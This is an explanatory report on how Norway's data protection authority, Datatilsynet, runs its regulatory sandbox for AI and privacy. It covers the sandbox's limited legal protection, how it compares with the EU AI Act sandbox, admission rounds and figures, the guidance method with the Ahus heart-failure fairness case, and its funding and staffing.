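# How Datatilsynet's AI sandbox works: selection, guidance and exit reports

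## What the sandbox is and what legal protection it gives

Datatilsynet is Norway's independent data protection authority. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which applies in Norway through the Personal Data Act. Since 2020 it has also run a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator works closely with selected projects for a limited time. Datatilsynet describes the offer as free guidance for a handful of organisations "in exchange for full openness about the assessments that are made". Each project closes with an exit report, a public document that sets out the legal assessments. (Denmark's data protection authority has the same name and runs its own sandbox, which is a separate scheme.)

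Datatilsynet both gives guidance and enforces the GDPR. Its corrective measures under the regulation are to reprimand an organisation, order changes, ban a use of personal data, or impose a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same regulation makes it responsible for advice. *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025* (2025), from the Norwegian digitalisation ministry (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet), lists both supervision and guidance as Datatilsynet's statutory tasks. This is slightly uncomfortable for a company, which has to show its unsolved problems to the body that could later penalise it. But the dual role also makes the advice worth having, because a law firm can offer an opinion on an unsettled provision, but only Datatilsynet can explain its own reading.

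The authority also takes part to see how organisations use AI in practice. It intends to use what it learns from participants in its guidance, casework and inspection methods, so the sandbox also informs its enforcement.

### From a two-year trial to a permanent scheme

Erna Solberg's government announced a data protection sandbox in its national AI strategy of January 2020. Regulatory sandboxes started in finance, where supervisors in several countries let firms test a product on a limited number of customers for a limited time under close supervision. Agenda Kaupang's *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (2023), an external evaluation of the Norwegian scheme, describes what the government hoped to gain by applying the method to data protection. Companies would understand the legal requirements better and get from testing to market sooner, and their finished systems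 would serve as examples for others. Authorities would learn about new technology early enough to spot risks and write guidance, and would work with industry to identify sectors that needed their own codes of conduct. Individuals and society would benefit because development would stay within responsible limits.

Datatilsynet launched the sandbox in autumn 2020 with extra money from the state budget and planned to run it for two years. The first full year of operation was 2021. The sandbox was modelled on that of the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which had completed a pilot in September 2020. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Regulatory Sandboxes are Gaining Traction with European Data Protection Authorities* (2021) counts Norway's as one of two European schemes that followed the British framework. The Norwegian trial admitted only projects that involved AI, while the British sandbox accepts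 innovative uses of personal data generally.

In autumn 2022 the government proposed permanent funding for the sandbox in its 2023 budget and redefined it as a sandbox for privacy-friendly innovation and digitalisation. AI is now one of several technologies in its mandate, though the projects that made the sandbox known were about AI. A later group of four projects focused on generative AI.

Much of what outsiders know about the sandbox's early years comes from the 2023 evaluation, which Datatilsynet commissioned from the consultancy Agenda Kaupang. The consultants delivered it in May 2023 with help from an AI researcher at the University of Agder and a lawyer at Deloitte. They held 25 interviews or conversations: 2 with Datatilsynet's staff and managers, 6 with project participants, 13 with outside experts and representatives of organisations, and 4 with the ministries that paid for the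 scheme (three of those four answered by e-mail). They also read project documents and web pages. Their main aim was to find out whether the sandbox produced effects that would not have occurred without it, which is hard to establish from interviews, particularly when the people best placed to answer had received free help. They looked only briefly at effects inside Datatilsynet and did not examine the sandbox's internal organisation. They also left out cost-effectiveness, so the evaluation cannot settle whether the money would have done more good elsewhere. It is a good source on how the scheme worked and how people close to it regarded it.

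### What Datatilsynet offers, and what it withholds

Datatilsynet publishes the sandbox's terms in a document called the framework, which covers its aims, admission criteria and working method. According to Agenda Kaupang's summary of the framework's legal content, participants get advice through dialogue, but Datatilsynet cannot exempt them from the rules. The sandbox is not an approval scheme, and it has no test platform or technical infrastructure to lend. The advice may include help with a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the written assessment of risks to individuals that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing.

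The sandbox offers no exemptions because the GDPR, which protects the people whose data an organisation uses, gives national authorities no general power to set those protections aside for a promising project. A financial supervisor, by contrast, can sometimes relax a licensing condition that it administers itself. Any processing of personal data must have a legal basis, and an organisation that lacks one still lacks it after joining the sandbox. Datatilsynet may help the organisation find a basis it had overlooked or a design that needs less data.

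The advice is also not binding. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox on AI* (2025), an entry in its database of national AI policies, classifies the initiative as non-binding. In an exit report on DAM, an AI tool for archiving and record-keeping in public bodies, Datatilsynet states that participants are free to decide whether to follow the advice. It concludes that public bodies have a legal basis for using the tool as decision support, but that it is uncertain whether this basis also covers training the model further on personal data that has not been anonymised. Datatilsynet also recommends measures such as guidelines that prohibit or limit private e-mails. A formal decision would have found a breach or ordered the public body to do something, whereas this advice leaves the body to decide for itself whether to go on to the further training.

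Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data therefore remains responsible for that processing. Taking part in the sandbox does not transfer any of this responsibility to Datatilsynet, even if the organisation follows all the advice it receives.

One sentence in the framework comes close to legal protection. *Norway's DPA encourages and invites sandbox applications*, by Dresner and Linkomies, translates it as saying that the authority "has no intention of implementing corrective measures" while the organisations participate. DataEthics' *Sandbox for responsible artificial intelligence* gives a slightly different version, in which the restraint applies "during the development process". The difference could matter to a participant whose system is already in use when the project starts, because the first version requires only participation, while the second might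 not cover a live service.

On either reading, it is a statement of intention and does not waive Datatilsynet's powers. Those powers come from the GDPR, so a national authority could hardly waive them by publishing a web page. The statement probably still has practical value. Companies would soon stop applying if Datatilsynet invited them to describe their difficulties and then fined them for what they said, so it has good reason to keep its word. But a cautious lawyer would point out to a client that participants are relying on the authority's interest in its own reputation.

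### Where a participant remains exposed

Complaints are the most immediate gap in this protection. Anyone who believes that an organisation is misusing their personal data can complain to Datatilsynet, and the GDPR obliges the authority to handle the complaint and investigate it as far as is appropriate. The complainant has not agreed to anything in the framework. If a customer complained about a participant halfway through a project, Datatilsynet would have to reconcile its duty to that customer with its stated intention to show the company restraint, and Agenda Kaupang's summary of the framework mentions no procedure for doing so. The customer could also claim compensation directly in court, and Datatilsynet's restraint would not affect that claim.

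The statement about corrective measures applies only during the stay, which the framework expects to last three to six months, while a service that grows out of the project may run for years. The statement also doesn't protect the organisation from a later case over what it did during the stay. In such a case, the guidance could help or hurt the organisation, because the GDPR requires authorities to weigh negligence and intent when they set a fine. An organisation that followed the guidance carefully would have a good argument that it had acted responsibly, but one that heard about a problem in a workshop and carried on regardless could not plead ignorance. The openness that Datatilsynet requires adds a little to this risk, because the published report may draw critics' attention to the point on which the law is unclear.

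Personvernnemnda, the Norwegian privacy appeals board, hears appeals against Datatilsynet's decisions, and cases can then go to the courts. Neither the board nor the courts have to accept an interpretation that Datatilsynet's staff reached in a sandbox project. Data protection authorities in other countries can also disagree with it, which matters to a company that plans to sell abroad.

Finally, an AI system can break laws that have little to do with privacy. Datatilsynet can advise on the statutes it supervises. According to DataEthics, these include the acts on police registers, health registers, health research and patient records, as well as the rules on camera surveillance and on employers' access to e-mail. For neighbouring fields, such as the acts on public administration and freedom of information, it may bring in other authorities. For example, Datatilsynet and the Financial Supervisory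 Authority jointly guided a project by the insurance industry body Finans Norge Forsikringsdrift, which wanted a channel for tips from the public about suspected fraud. Joint guidance gives a participant a fuller answer, but the statement about corrective measures comes from Datatilsynet alone and does not cover other regulators, such as those for medical devices or equal treatment.

### The AI Act sandbox

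The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a different kind of sandbox with stronger legal protection. Every member state must have at least one, where companies can develop and test AI systems under supervision before putting them on the market. Norway has decided to set one up as well. It is separate from Datatilsynet's sandbox and has its own legal basis, and a different organisation will host it.

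In *Sandkasser etter KI-forordningen*, a presentation from the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency (Digdir), Schultz lists an "exemption" from fines among the reasons a company might join an AI Act sandbox. Her quotation marks fit, because the protection is limited. Under Article 57 of the Act, authorities may not fine a participant for breaches of the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The participant remains liable for damage to third parties, and the authorities can still halt the testing. The bar on fines also covers other laws if the authorities responsible for those laws took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance. Oddly, this means that a Norwegian company can gain a statutory defence against GDPR fines if Datatilsynet helps to supervise its project in the AI Act sandbox, but gets only a statement of intent if the same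 officials advise it in Datatilsynet's own sandbox.

The other large difference is that Article 59 gives participants legal permission to reuse personal data that was lawfully collected for another purpose, and Datatilsynet has no equivalent to offer. Participants must use the data to develop systems that serve certain public interests. Schultz mentions public health, safety, climate, critical infrastructure and better public services. The conditions are strict: anonymised or synthetic data must be inadequate for the task, the work must take place in an isolated environment, and the participant must delete the data afterwards. For a developer whose only difficulty is the lack of a legal basis for using training data, this permission could still decide whether the project is possible.

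The AI Act sandbox is less generous in other respects. It serves providers, the companies that develop AI systems or place them on the market, while Datatilsynet has also accepted organisations that only use a finished product. The Commission's detailed rules of 10 November 2026, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), allow authorities to charge larger companies the actual cost of the service. Small firms and public bodies pay only in exceptional cases. Completing the AI Act sandbox does not amount to approval either, and it creates no presumption that the system conforms to the Act, although the bodies that assess conformity should take the exit report into account and speed up their work to a reasonable extent.

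Norway began preparing in 2025. On 27 June, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet sent identical instructions to Datatilsynet, Digdir and the communications authority Nkom to establish the sandbox together. It would sit in KI Norge, a new AI unit within Digdir, and Digdir would lead the work. Nkom was to coordinate market surveillance under the Act. Datatilsynet was to join the projects that process personal data and monitor that processing. The ministry wanted a final plan by 10 September and a final proposal for organisation and decision-making by 14 November. It also asked the three agencies, all of which would now be giving guidance on AI, to agree on who should give which guidance.

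The legislation has since fallen behind schedule. The Norwegian Government had planned for a Norwegian AI act to take effect from late summer 2026, according to its *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*. In August 2026, the then digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, said there would be a consultation in the autumn and, if possible, a bill in spring 2027, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). Even this timetable depends on talks with the EU about taking the AI Act into the European Economic Area agreement, through which Norway adopts single-market law. The consultation opened on 30 October, according to *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026), and changes no existing rule.

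Norway has no AI act in force in December 2026, but KI Norge started in mid-June. Its director, Hans Christian Holte, said it would grow gradually (Kragh, 2026, *DIG-partner with new body to promote fast and ethical AI-use*). There is no public sign that its sandbox has opened.

The EU has given its member states more time to set up AI sandboxes. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, the date that Bundesnetzagentur's *Fostering innovation* still gives. VdA notes that an amendment to the AI Act moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Neither deadline binds Norway until the Act becomes part of the EEA agreement. The Commission encourages pilot projects before countries have formally designated their authorities, so Norway could in principle run a trial earlier. But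 without the Act in Norwegian law, the trial could not offer the statutory bar on fines or the permission to reuse data.

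## How projects are chosen

Norwegian organisations that want this kind of help with data protection still have to apply to Datatilsynet's own sandbox, which has few places. In the first four rounds, Datatilsynet received 63 applications and admitted 13 participants.

### The admission requirements

The original framework set four requirements, which Agenda Kaupang lists:

1. The project uses AI or concerns it in some other way.
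2. It benefits individuals or society.
3. It can gain from taking part.
4. It falls under the Norwegian Datatilsynet as the competent supervisory authority.

The AI requirement was easy to meet because the framework used the national AI strategy's definition, which covers systems that interpret data and act on it to reach a given goal. To benefit from taking part, an applicant needed specific data protection problems that hindered a service. The requirement about Datatilsynet's authority matters mainly to international companies, because the GDPR puts the data protection authority in the country of a company's main establishment in charge of cross-border processing.

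A project that met all four criteria could still lose out to others. Datatilsynet preferred questions where it was unclear how to interpret and apply the law, and it wanted answers that other organisations could use. Its examples included AI combined with biometrics or wearable technology, ways to explain a system to its users, and ways to avoid discrimination. It also wanted a mix of private and public participants, large and small, so a good hospital project may lose its place because another hospital has applied.

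The wider mandate of 2023 removed the requirement that projects involve AI, and nothing in the ministry's allocation letter for that year affects the other three requirements. A few months later, Agenda Kaupang had no information on what the change would mean in practice, but a project that ended in 2025 gives some idea. According to Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2025*, Akershus University Hospital (Ahus) wanted to know what it had to assess before using a national power-of-attorney service for patients it follows up at home. This question concerns who may act for a patient and would be the same without any AI.

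### From application to decision

Applicants went through two stages. The first took little work and established whether the project was relevant. Those who continued discussed the project with Datatilsynet, refined or developed it, and then submitted a fuller application.

An interdisciplinary admissions committee within Datatilsynet interviewed every applicant, 25 in the first round. An external reference group helped assess the projects' benefit to society. Its members came from Innovation Norway (the state's business development agency), the Norwegian Computing Center (a research institute), the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud, and Tekna (a union for graduates in science and technology). The steering group, made up of Datatilsynet's management, then made the final decision. Management still had this role in 2024, according to that year's annual report from Datatilsynet.

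The outside bodies therefore only advise, and only on one criterion. None of the four specifically represents consumers or patients, although the Ombud comes close to representing people at risk of discrimination. Norway is also a small country, and the advisers sometimes take part in projects or apply to the sandbox themselves. The Ombud worked with Datatilsynet and Ahus on bias in a tool for predicting heart failure, and the Norwegian Computing Center applied in 2025.

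All the participants whom Agenda Kaupang interviewed thought the application process worked well, and applicants found the criteria clear. But the participants had all been accepted, and a rejected company might have described the process differently. One comment in the evaluation was that applicants who found the criteria hard to understand could take this as a sign that their project did not suit the sandbox. That is probably true of some projects, but the same difficulty could also put off a small company with a good project and no lawyer.

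The ministry requires Datatilsynet to report each year on how many projects it admits, what type they are and why it chose them. Where relevant, Datatilsynet must also explain why it turned others down.

### The first four rounds

Agenda Kaupang reproduces Datatilsynet's figures for the first four rounds, from which the admission rates follow.

| Deadline | Applications | Private | Public | Admitted | Admission rate |
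|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2021 | 25 | 14 | 11 | 4 | 16% |
| 15 September 2021 | 21 | 15 | 6 | 4 | 19% |
| 25 March 2022 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 27% |
| 1 February 2023 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 33% |
| Total | 63 | 41 | 22 | 13 | 21% |

The admission rate doubled because applications fell by three quarters while places only halved. The increase is weak evidence that applications improved or that Datatilsynet lowered its standards. Capacity probably limited admissions in 2021, when Datatilsynet admitted four participants from each of two much larger groups of applicants. In its annual report for that year, Datatilsynet acknowledged that the sandbox took internal capacity from other work.

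The evaluation gives a total of four projects for the second round but describes only three: Finterai, which wanted to help banks detect money laundering without sharing customer data; Helse Bergen, a hospital trust that wanted to predict readmissions; and a joint entry for the software company Simplifai and the Norwegian Water Resources and Energy Directorate (NVE). Most likely, the table counts Simplifai and NVE separately. They had different questions. Datatilsynet's *Simplifai and NVE* describes work with Simplifai on whether public bodies may use its archiving tool, and with NVE on how a public body should buy such a tool. Datatilsynet's headline from November 2021 lists three subjects for the round (money laundering, archiving and frail patients), and its list of exit reports, *Reports from the sandbox projects*, has one report for the pair. Agenda Kaupang's count of ten completed projects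 by April 2023 also works only if the pair is one project. This evidence is not conclusive, but it makes a forgotten fourth project unlikely. Counted by project, the total is 12 admitted out of 63, or 19 per cent.

Private organisations sent almost two thirds of the applications but got about half of the places. If NVE counts separately and the transport company Ruter counts as public, since Oslo and Akershus own it, seven of the 13 participants were public and six were private. On that count, 32 per cent of public applicants succeeded, compared with 15 per cent of private ones. If Ruter counts as private, the rates are 27 and 17 per cent. The numbers are too small to prove a preference, but they are what one would expect if Datatilsynet was trying to balance the two sectors.

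Health was the largest field, with 19 applications, followed by finance with 11 and welfare with seven, including several from NAV, the labour and welfare administration. Agenda Kaupang finds health's lead unsurprising, given how much patient data the Norwegian health service holds. Health did not dominate the admitted projects, however. Three were clearly about health: those of Helse Bergen, Ahus and Age Labs, a company that looks for early signs of disease in biobank data. Only Finterai clearly came from finance.

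### Why applications fell

Datatilsynet received 46 applications in 2021, 11 in 2022 and six in the early 2023 round. It said applications fell in 2022 because it had publicised the round less widely and been more precise about the projects it wanted. For 2023, it again cited less active marketing before the deadline.

The evaluation's appendix gives some support to the marketing explanation. On 30 August 2021, about two weeks before the deadline for the second round, Datatilsynet e-mailed a reminder about a webinar on privacy and AI to 4,633 recipients. Its newsletters before the next two deadlines went to 297 and 499 recipients. The information meetings for applicants drew 15 people in 2022 and nine in 2023. By then, the regular newsletter had more subscribers than in 2021. However, several outside experts told Agenda Kaupang that the sandbox mostly reached "the congregation", people who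 already followed Datatilsynet's work.

Datatilsynet told the consultants that many applications in the first couple of rounds were more about whether the applicant had a legal basis for using its data than about the themes the authority hoped to explore. The consultants suspect that some applicants had misunderstood what a regulatory sandbox is. If more precise calls for applications deterred these applicants, the sandbox lost little. Datatilsynet has since developed an e-learning course on legal basis with the organisation Digital Norway, which takes less work than answering this common question through sandbox projects.

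A project could be chosen even if it was unclear whether it was lawful. NAV joined in the first round to find out whether it could lawfully use AI to predict which people on sick leave would need follow-up, and Helse Bergen had a similar aim. The deciding factor was presumably whether the answer would be new and useful to others.

The figures do not separate suitable applications from unsuitable ones, so they cannot show how much each cause contributed. Agenda Kaupang accepts that weaker marketing may have played a part and adds that, to its knowledge, applications to other European sandboxes had also fallen, which would mean that some causes were not specific to Norway. One participant knew of larger companies that were wary of talking to Datatilsynet, a problem that more advertising would not solve. The consultants did not think fewer applications were necessarily a problem, provided that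 the projects were well focused and useful to others, but they thought six was low enough to threaten the variety of organisations and subjects.

### Generative AI and the call to banks

Datatilsynet announced the four projects of the fifth round on 21 December 2023. All four involved generative AI, though DataGuidance's *Norway* reports that Datatilsynet had not planned this. Applicants propose the topics in an open call, and a year after the release of ChatGPT many organisations had the same questions.

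For the next call, Datatilsynet and Finanstilsynet, the financial supervisory authority, chose the subject first. In Finanstilsynet's *Invitasjon til regulatorisk sandkasse* (2024), published on 14 November, they invited banks to propose projects on sharing data to fight economic crime. They chose this subject because the rules seemed to conflict. Banks have to prevent money laundering, but data protection law, duties of confidentiality and parts of the money laundering legislation itself restrict what they may tell each other.

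Applicants had about nine weeks to apply. Finanstilsynet's form asked them to describe the project and its progress, the legal obstacles they wanted to examine, their partners, and their plans for after the sandbox. It also asked for a timetable, an estimate of the resources they needed, and success criteria and how they would be measured. The form had no separate question about AI or benefit to society, which the theme of the call had largely settled. Applicants' names would normally be public, but not the contents of their applications.

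Five applications arrived by the deadline of 17 January 2025 (Finanstilsynet's *Korrigert* (2025) corrects an earlier count of four). A month later the authorities admitted all five, as Finanstilsynet's *Fem prosjekter tas inn i den regulatoriske sandkassen for å utforske datadeling* (2025) reports:

- DNB, Nordea, Sparebank 1, Eika and the Norwegian Computing Center, on sharing information about fraud.
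- BankID BankAxept, on collecting and sharing more data from the sites where customers use its services.
- BN Bank and a tax research centre at the Norwegian University of Life Sciences, on making better use of what banks already collect and report about economic crime.
- Finans Norge Forsikringsdrift, on insurance fraud.
- Eika Gruppen and the consultancy KPMG, on centralising work against money laundering for the group's banks.

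Every applicant was admitted, so the real selection took place when the authorities chose the theme and decided whom to invite. Even so, the call reached an insurance body and a university as well as banks. Datatilsynet's annual report for 2025 gives the number of joint projects as four in some places and five in others. Its list of exit reports includes four from the joint sandbox, all dated 18 February 2026, but none for BN Bank and the university.

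### Continuous admission

In 2025 Datatilsynet adopted a new working method to admit projects continuously and get findings out faster, according to its annual report. Finanstilsynet has made the same change in its own sandbox.

Applicants no longer have to wait for a deadline. The first four deadlines were six to ten months apart, so a company that just missed one could wait longer than the three to six months planned for a whole project. But Datatilsynet can no longer compare all the applications at once. If it accepts a reasonable project in March, it may not have the staff for a better one in May, and it has to watch the balance between sectors over time instead of settling it in one meeting. Outsiders also no longer get the figures that each round produced.

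The current criteria are less clear. In March 2026, Datatilsynet's English landing page gave no admission criteria, deadline or application form. Finanstilsynet is more explicit about its own sandbox. It asks whether the service is genuinely new, whether it needs the sandbox to become a reality, and whether the company is ready to start. For Datatilsynet's sandbox, the safest course for an interested organisation is to assume that the original requirements still apply, except the one about AI, and to contact the authority before writing anything long.

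### Themes and breadth

The call to banks resembled what Agenda Kaupang had recommended in 2023. The consultants advised Datatilsynet to consider prioritising particular areas, as its British counterpart does, and to choose them by risk and importance. They also suggested recruiting projects on subjects, and from organisations, that could benefit many others. Some outside experts had complained that the existing projects were too narrow, such as the heart project at Ahus, which they considered very technical and hard for non-specialists to follow.

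A theme makes it easier to produce answers that a whole industry can use, and it can bring in a second regulator whose rules matter just as much. But it also narrows the range of projects. At the end of 2025, five of Datatilsynet's eight ongoing projects belonged to the joint finance sandbox, and large banks or established industry bodies backed most of them. A start-up with an unusual idea in education, for example, would have found less room that year. Choosing themes also requires the authority to predict what will matter, and nobody at Datatilsynet had planned for generative AI in 2023.

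A round with two to four places cannot represent the whole economy, so a broad mix of projects has to build up over several years. Changing the theme between rounds can help. Finance, for example, sent 11 applications to the first four rounds, but only one selected project was clearly from that sector. Datatilsynet could also attract a wider range of applicants by recruiting among groups that Agenda Kaupang found knew little about the sandbox, such as municipalities and regional business clusters.

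Recruiting companies directly could be unfair to their competitors. Officials in the ministries that funded the sandbox stressed that taking part must not give a company a competitive advantage, which is one reason Datatilsynet has to publish the results. Some participants had already applied because Datatilsynet encouraged them to, but the open deadline at least gave their competitors the same chance. If Datatilsynet approaches companies and admits them one at a time, it will need to explain its choices more fully than it did when all applicants had the same deadline.

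## How the guidance is carried out and staffed

The first meeting after a project enters the sandbox is mostly about narrowing the project's scope. Applicants list their questions in the application form, but most projects raise more legal issues than anyone could settle in a few months. In *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, Paul and Åm (2025) studied how Datatilsynet's officials see their work in the sandbox. The officials said the questions to examine and the activities to carry out are chosen at this meeting, and that they also consider what other organisations could learn from the answers.

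How long this takes depends on how far the project has come. Helse Bergen arrived with a finished system for predicting readmissions, so the work was about how to operate it responsibly. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) came with the much more open question of whether a public body could lawfully use Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Its project mapped 15 typical administrative processes and picked three to examine: gathering information for white papers, writing meeting notes and handling cases by e-mail.

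### From project plan to draft report

Datatilsynet and the participant then write an individual project plan, which describes the guidance the participant needs and how they will prepare and carry it out. Datatilsynet publishes the plan. Under the framework, the guidance is expected to take three to five workshops over three to six months.

The partners in the AVT project, for example, wanted to analyse pupils' activity in digital learning tools, and they spent two workshops with Datatilsynet on the legal basis. They considered whether the processing could be based on a legal obligation on schools or on the GDPR's provision for tasks in the public interest. Schools must give every pupil a good education, but Datatilsynet argued that this did not clearly require an AI system that tracks each pupil's performance. It preferred the public interest provision, but concluded that existing Norwegian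 law did not give it enough support.

The rest of the programme varies. Datatilsynet can help with a DPIA, suggest technical or legal solutions, and put participants in touch with each other. Some projects have used focus groups to find out how end users understand a system. The parties start drafting the exit report while the workshops are still going on and finish it afterwards. Datatilsynet has normally been mainly responsible for the text, but in the joint finance sandbox it let Eika Gruppen and KPMG prepare the final report on their own project.

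A Datatilsynet project manager normally spends about half their time on a project, according to an official Paul and Åm interviewed. Two colleagues usually join, for example a lawyer and a technologist or social scientist, and communications staff help when needed. Because Datatilsynet has no test platform to lend, the participant has to provide the system, the data and most of the engineers.

### An example: predicting heart failure

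In 2022 Ahus brought its EKG AI algorithm to the sandbox. The hospital was developing it to estimate a patient's risk of heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and planned to use it to support clinicians' decisions. Datatilsynet summarises the question as whether such an algorithm can discriminate, and whether it is unjust if it diagnoses one type of patient better than another. This concerns a data protection authority because the GDPR requires any processing of personal data to be fair.

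The difficulty was that lawyers and engineers use the word "fair" differently. Ranjbar (who works at Ahus), Skolt and colleagues wrote a paper that came out of the project, *Fairness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It points out that regulators define fairness in general terms, while technical definitions usually need something to measure. The paper mentions two common technical approaches. Individual fairness means the system treats similar people similarly, which requires a measure of how similar two patients are. Statistical parity compares groups, and usually requires the system to give a positive result equally often in each.

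The choice of fairness measure matters. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 men and 60 of 1,000 women have heart failure. A perfect tool would flag 10 per cent of the men and 6 per cent of the women, so it would fail a test of statistical parity. A tool that flagged 80 people in each group would pass, but it would miss at least 20 sick men and wrongly flag at least 20 healthy women. For a diagnostic tool, it usually makes more sense to compare errors, such as the share of real cases missed in each group. The GDPR does not specify which of these measures a hospital should use.

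Agenda Kaupang reports that the project discussed whether EKG AI might be biased and produced specific proposals for preventing discrimination. The standard precautions for such a tool are to check that the training data represents the patients it will be used on, to measure accuracy separately for each group before and after launch, and to tell clinicians where the predictions are weaker. Measuring accuracy by group raises a data protection problem, because a hospital can only check for ethnic bias if it knows something about its patients' ethnicity, and the GDPR sets stricter conditions for using such data. A workshop can resolve such questions and identify where bias might arise, but only tests on patient data can show whether the algorithm is biased.

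### What participants thought of it

Participants in the first round had expected a finished method, but some found that Datatilsynet was still developing it. In some projects, the workshops largely determined the result, and participants wanted more contact between workshops. In others, the parties did most of the work by exchanging drafts and used the workshops to present what they had already agreed. Participants in those projects wanted more discussion. Later participants complained less about this. Datatilsynet had regarded the sandbox as an experiment from the start, and Agenda Kaupang thought it could have made this clearer to participants.

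Several projects took longer than planned. The participants did not mind much, because they thought the extra time had improved the results.

Participants most valued having a critical discussion partner. People who develop an AI system can become blind to its problems, and several participants found it useful when Datatilsynet's staff asked why they had chosen one approach over another. One had to explain its technology thoroughly to both caseworkers and end users, which it described as a wake-up call. It then used what it had learned to go ahead with a prototype. Another learned which system architecture would keep it from taking on too large a role under the GDPR. A large organisation with an ambitious project estimated that it had got 80 to 90 per cent of the way to its goal, and was content with that.

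Some participants admitted that lawyers could have made some of the same assessments, but doubted that a law firm could have provided the sandbox's other benefits. Datatilsynet's view carries more weight, particularly where there is no case law, and its involvement attracted experts in privacy and research who would not otherwise have come. It also introduced participants to others with similar problems and gave them a reason to set aside time for a project that might otherwise have seemed too risky. Agenda Kaupang concluded that participants were unlikely to have achieved the same gains another way.

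That conclusion is plausible, but nobody compared the participants with similar companies that had hired a good lawyer. Part of the benefit comes from Datatilsynet's position as the regulator, so it would exist even if the advice were no better than a law firm's.

*Både vaktbikkje og førerhund?* (2024), a later review of Datatilsynet as a whole by the Norwegian Agency for Public and Financial Management (DFØ), found some support for the sandbox outside its projects. Many of the organisations DFØ interviewed found Datatilsynet's ordinary guidance too vague and cited the sandbox as the kind of practical help they wanted more of. The sandbox's critics among them mostly wanted it to go further. One, who had worked closely with Datatilsynet for years, said there was "limited play in the sandbox" and suggested experimental legislation, which only lawmakers can provide.

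### What legal guidance misses

Participants' most serious criticism, which Agenda Kaupang shared, was that the projects focused too much on law and too little on technology. Datatilsynet could not match the expertise of participants with strong technical teams or give adequate technical advice to those without such teams. The second problem is more worrying, because a small company with no specialist in privacy technology may not know what to ask for.

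Datatilsynet's own staff conceded much of this. They told the consultants that they sometimes assumed a project could not be solved until the law was right, and that this could keep them from seeing technical solutions. When a project had a high level of technical expertise, it came from the participant.

In Finterai's project on money laundering, each bank has too few criminal transactions to learn from, but the banks cannot simply pool their customers' data. A purely legal discussion might end there, but Finterai proposed federated learning, in which each bank trains a model on its own data and passes on only what the model has learned. This changes the legal question because the transactions never leave the bank, but a trained model can sometimes reveal details of the data behind it. Datatilsynet describes federated learning as "presumed to be privacy friendly", and an authority needs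 engineers to check whether that presumption holds in a particular design.

Agenda Kaupang recommended more technical expertise, either on staff or from outside experts who join individual projects. Outside experts could also provide the sector knowledge that one participant had wanted. There is little sign that the balance between legal and technical guidance changed quickly. Paul and Åm, whose research ran to the end of 2024, found that most of the guidance still concerned data protection law, despite the mixed teams. DFØ also told Datatilsynet to recruit and keep more technologists, and noted that it has to compete with other state bodies for them.

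### Money and people

Six ministries paid for the sandbox during its trial period. Agenda Kaupang gives their contributions in millions of kroner:

| Ministry (2022 name) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Government and Regional Development | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Labour and Social Inclusion | – | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Health and Care Services | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Education and Research | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
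| Trade, Industry and Fisheries | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Transport | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 9.0 | 9.2 |

The permanent scheme is smaller. Regjeringen's *2025 tildelingsbrev datatilsynet*, the government's allocation letter for that year, earmarked 6 million kroner for the sandbox. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev 2026* (2026) repeats the amount, out of a total budget of 91.6 million. A further 3.9 million is for Datatilsynet's work on the separate AI Act sandbox.

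Rising salaries have added to the effect of the cut in the grant. Datatilsynet reports salary costs of about 834,000 kroner per full-time equivalent in 2022 and 1,067,000 in 2025. If spent entirely on salaries, the 2022 grant would have paid for 11 full-time posts and the 2025 grant for between five and six.

The coordinator was the only person who worked full time on the sandbox in 2025. Datatilsynet borrowed everyone else, including lawyers, technologists, social scientists, and administrative and communications staff, from its other work. It had only 65 employees at the end of the year, 12 of whom were students in quarter-time posts.

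Complaints to Datatilsynet from individuals rose from 902 in 2024 to 1,848 in 2025, partly because people had begun using AI to write them. Datatilsynet has to handle these complaints but can choose how many sandbox projects to take on, so the sandbox is an obvious place to save time when the caseload grows. Even before this increase, DFØ found the staff divided over the sandbox. Most thought it was useful, but some objected that it delayed other cases, when complaints already took about a year. Others wanted to use the sandbox method more widely and said they already did much the same in ordinary guidance meetings, with fewer resources.

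It is hard to tell who was right, because Datatilsynet did not record how much time its staff spent on most tasks. The grant shows what the government intended to spend, but the real cost could be higher. Agenda Kaupang considered the money enough, overall, to compensate for the project managers the sandbox borrowed. But a department that lends out an experienced specialist for six months goes without that person's knowledge, even if it is paid for the hours.

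### The 2025 reorganisation

The borrowing also made the projects harder to run. A case officer who became project manager had to both manage the schedule and lead the legal work, and some were clearly unwilling to do it again. Agenda Kaupang therefore suggested permanent, experienced project leaders who knew the sandbox method. They would not usually be experts in a project's subject, but they would keep the project moving and leave the specialists free to give advice.

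The 2025 allocation letter required Datatilsynet to follow up Agenda Kaupang's evaluation. That year Datatilsynet changed how it admits projects, how it works with them and how long its reports are. It also reorganised the sandbox to make the work smoother and the guidance more targeted, which it says is in line with the evaluation. It now also uses the sandbox method in its general guidance work.

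A full-time coordinator only partly meets the call for permanent project leaders. The coordinator can pass on what worked in earlier projects so that new teams don't start from scratch. But if each of the eight projects under way at the end of 2025 still needed a half-time manager, together they would have needed the equivalent of four full-time managers. The annual report mentions one coordinator and borrowed staff, so case officers presumably still run most projects. The workload may be lighter than before, since Finanstilsynet shared the work on the finance projects and the reports have become shorter.

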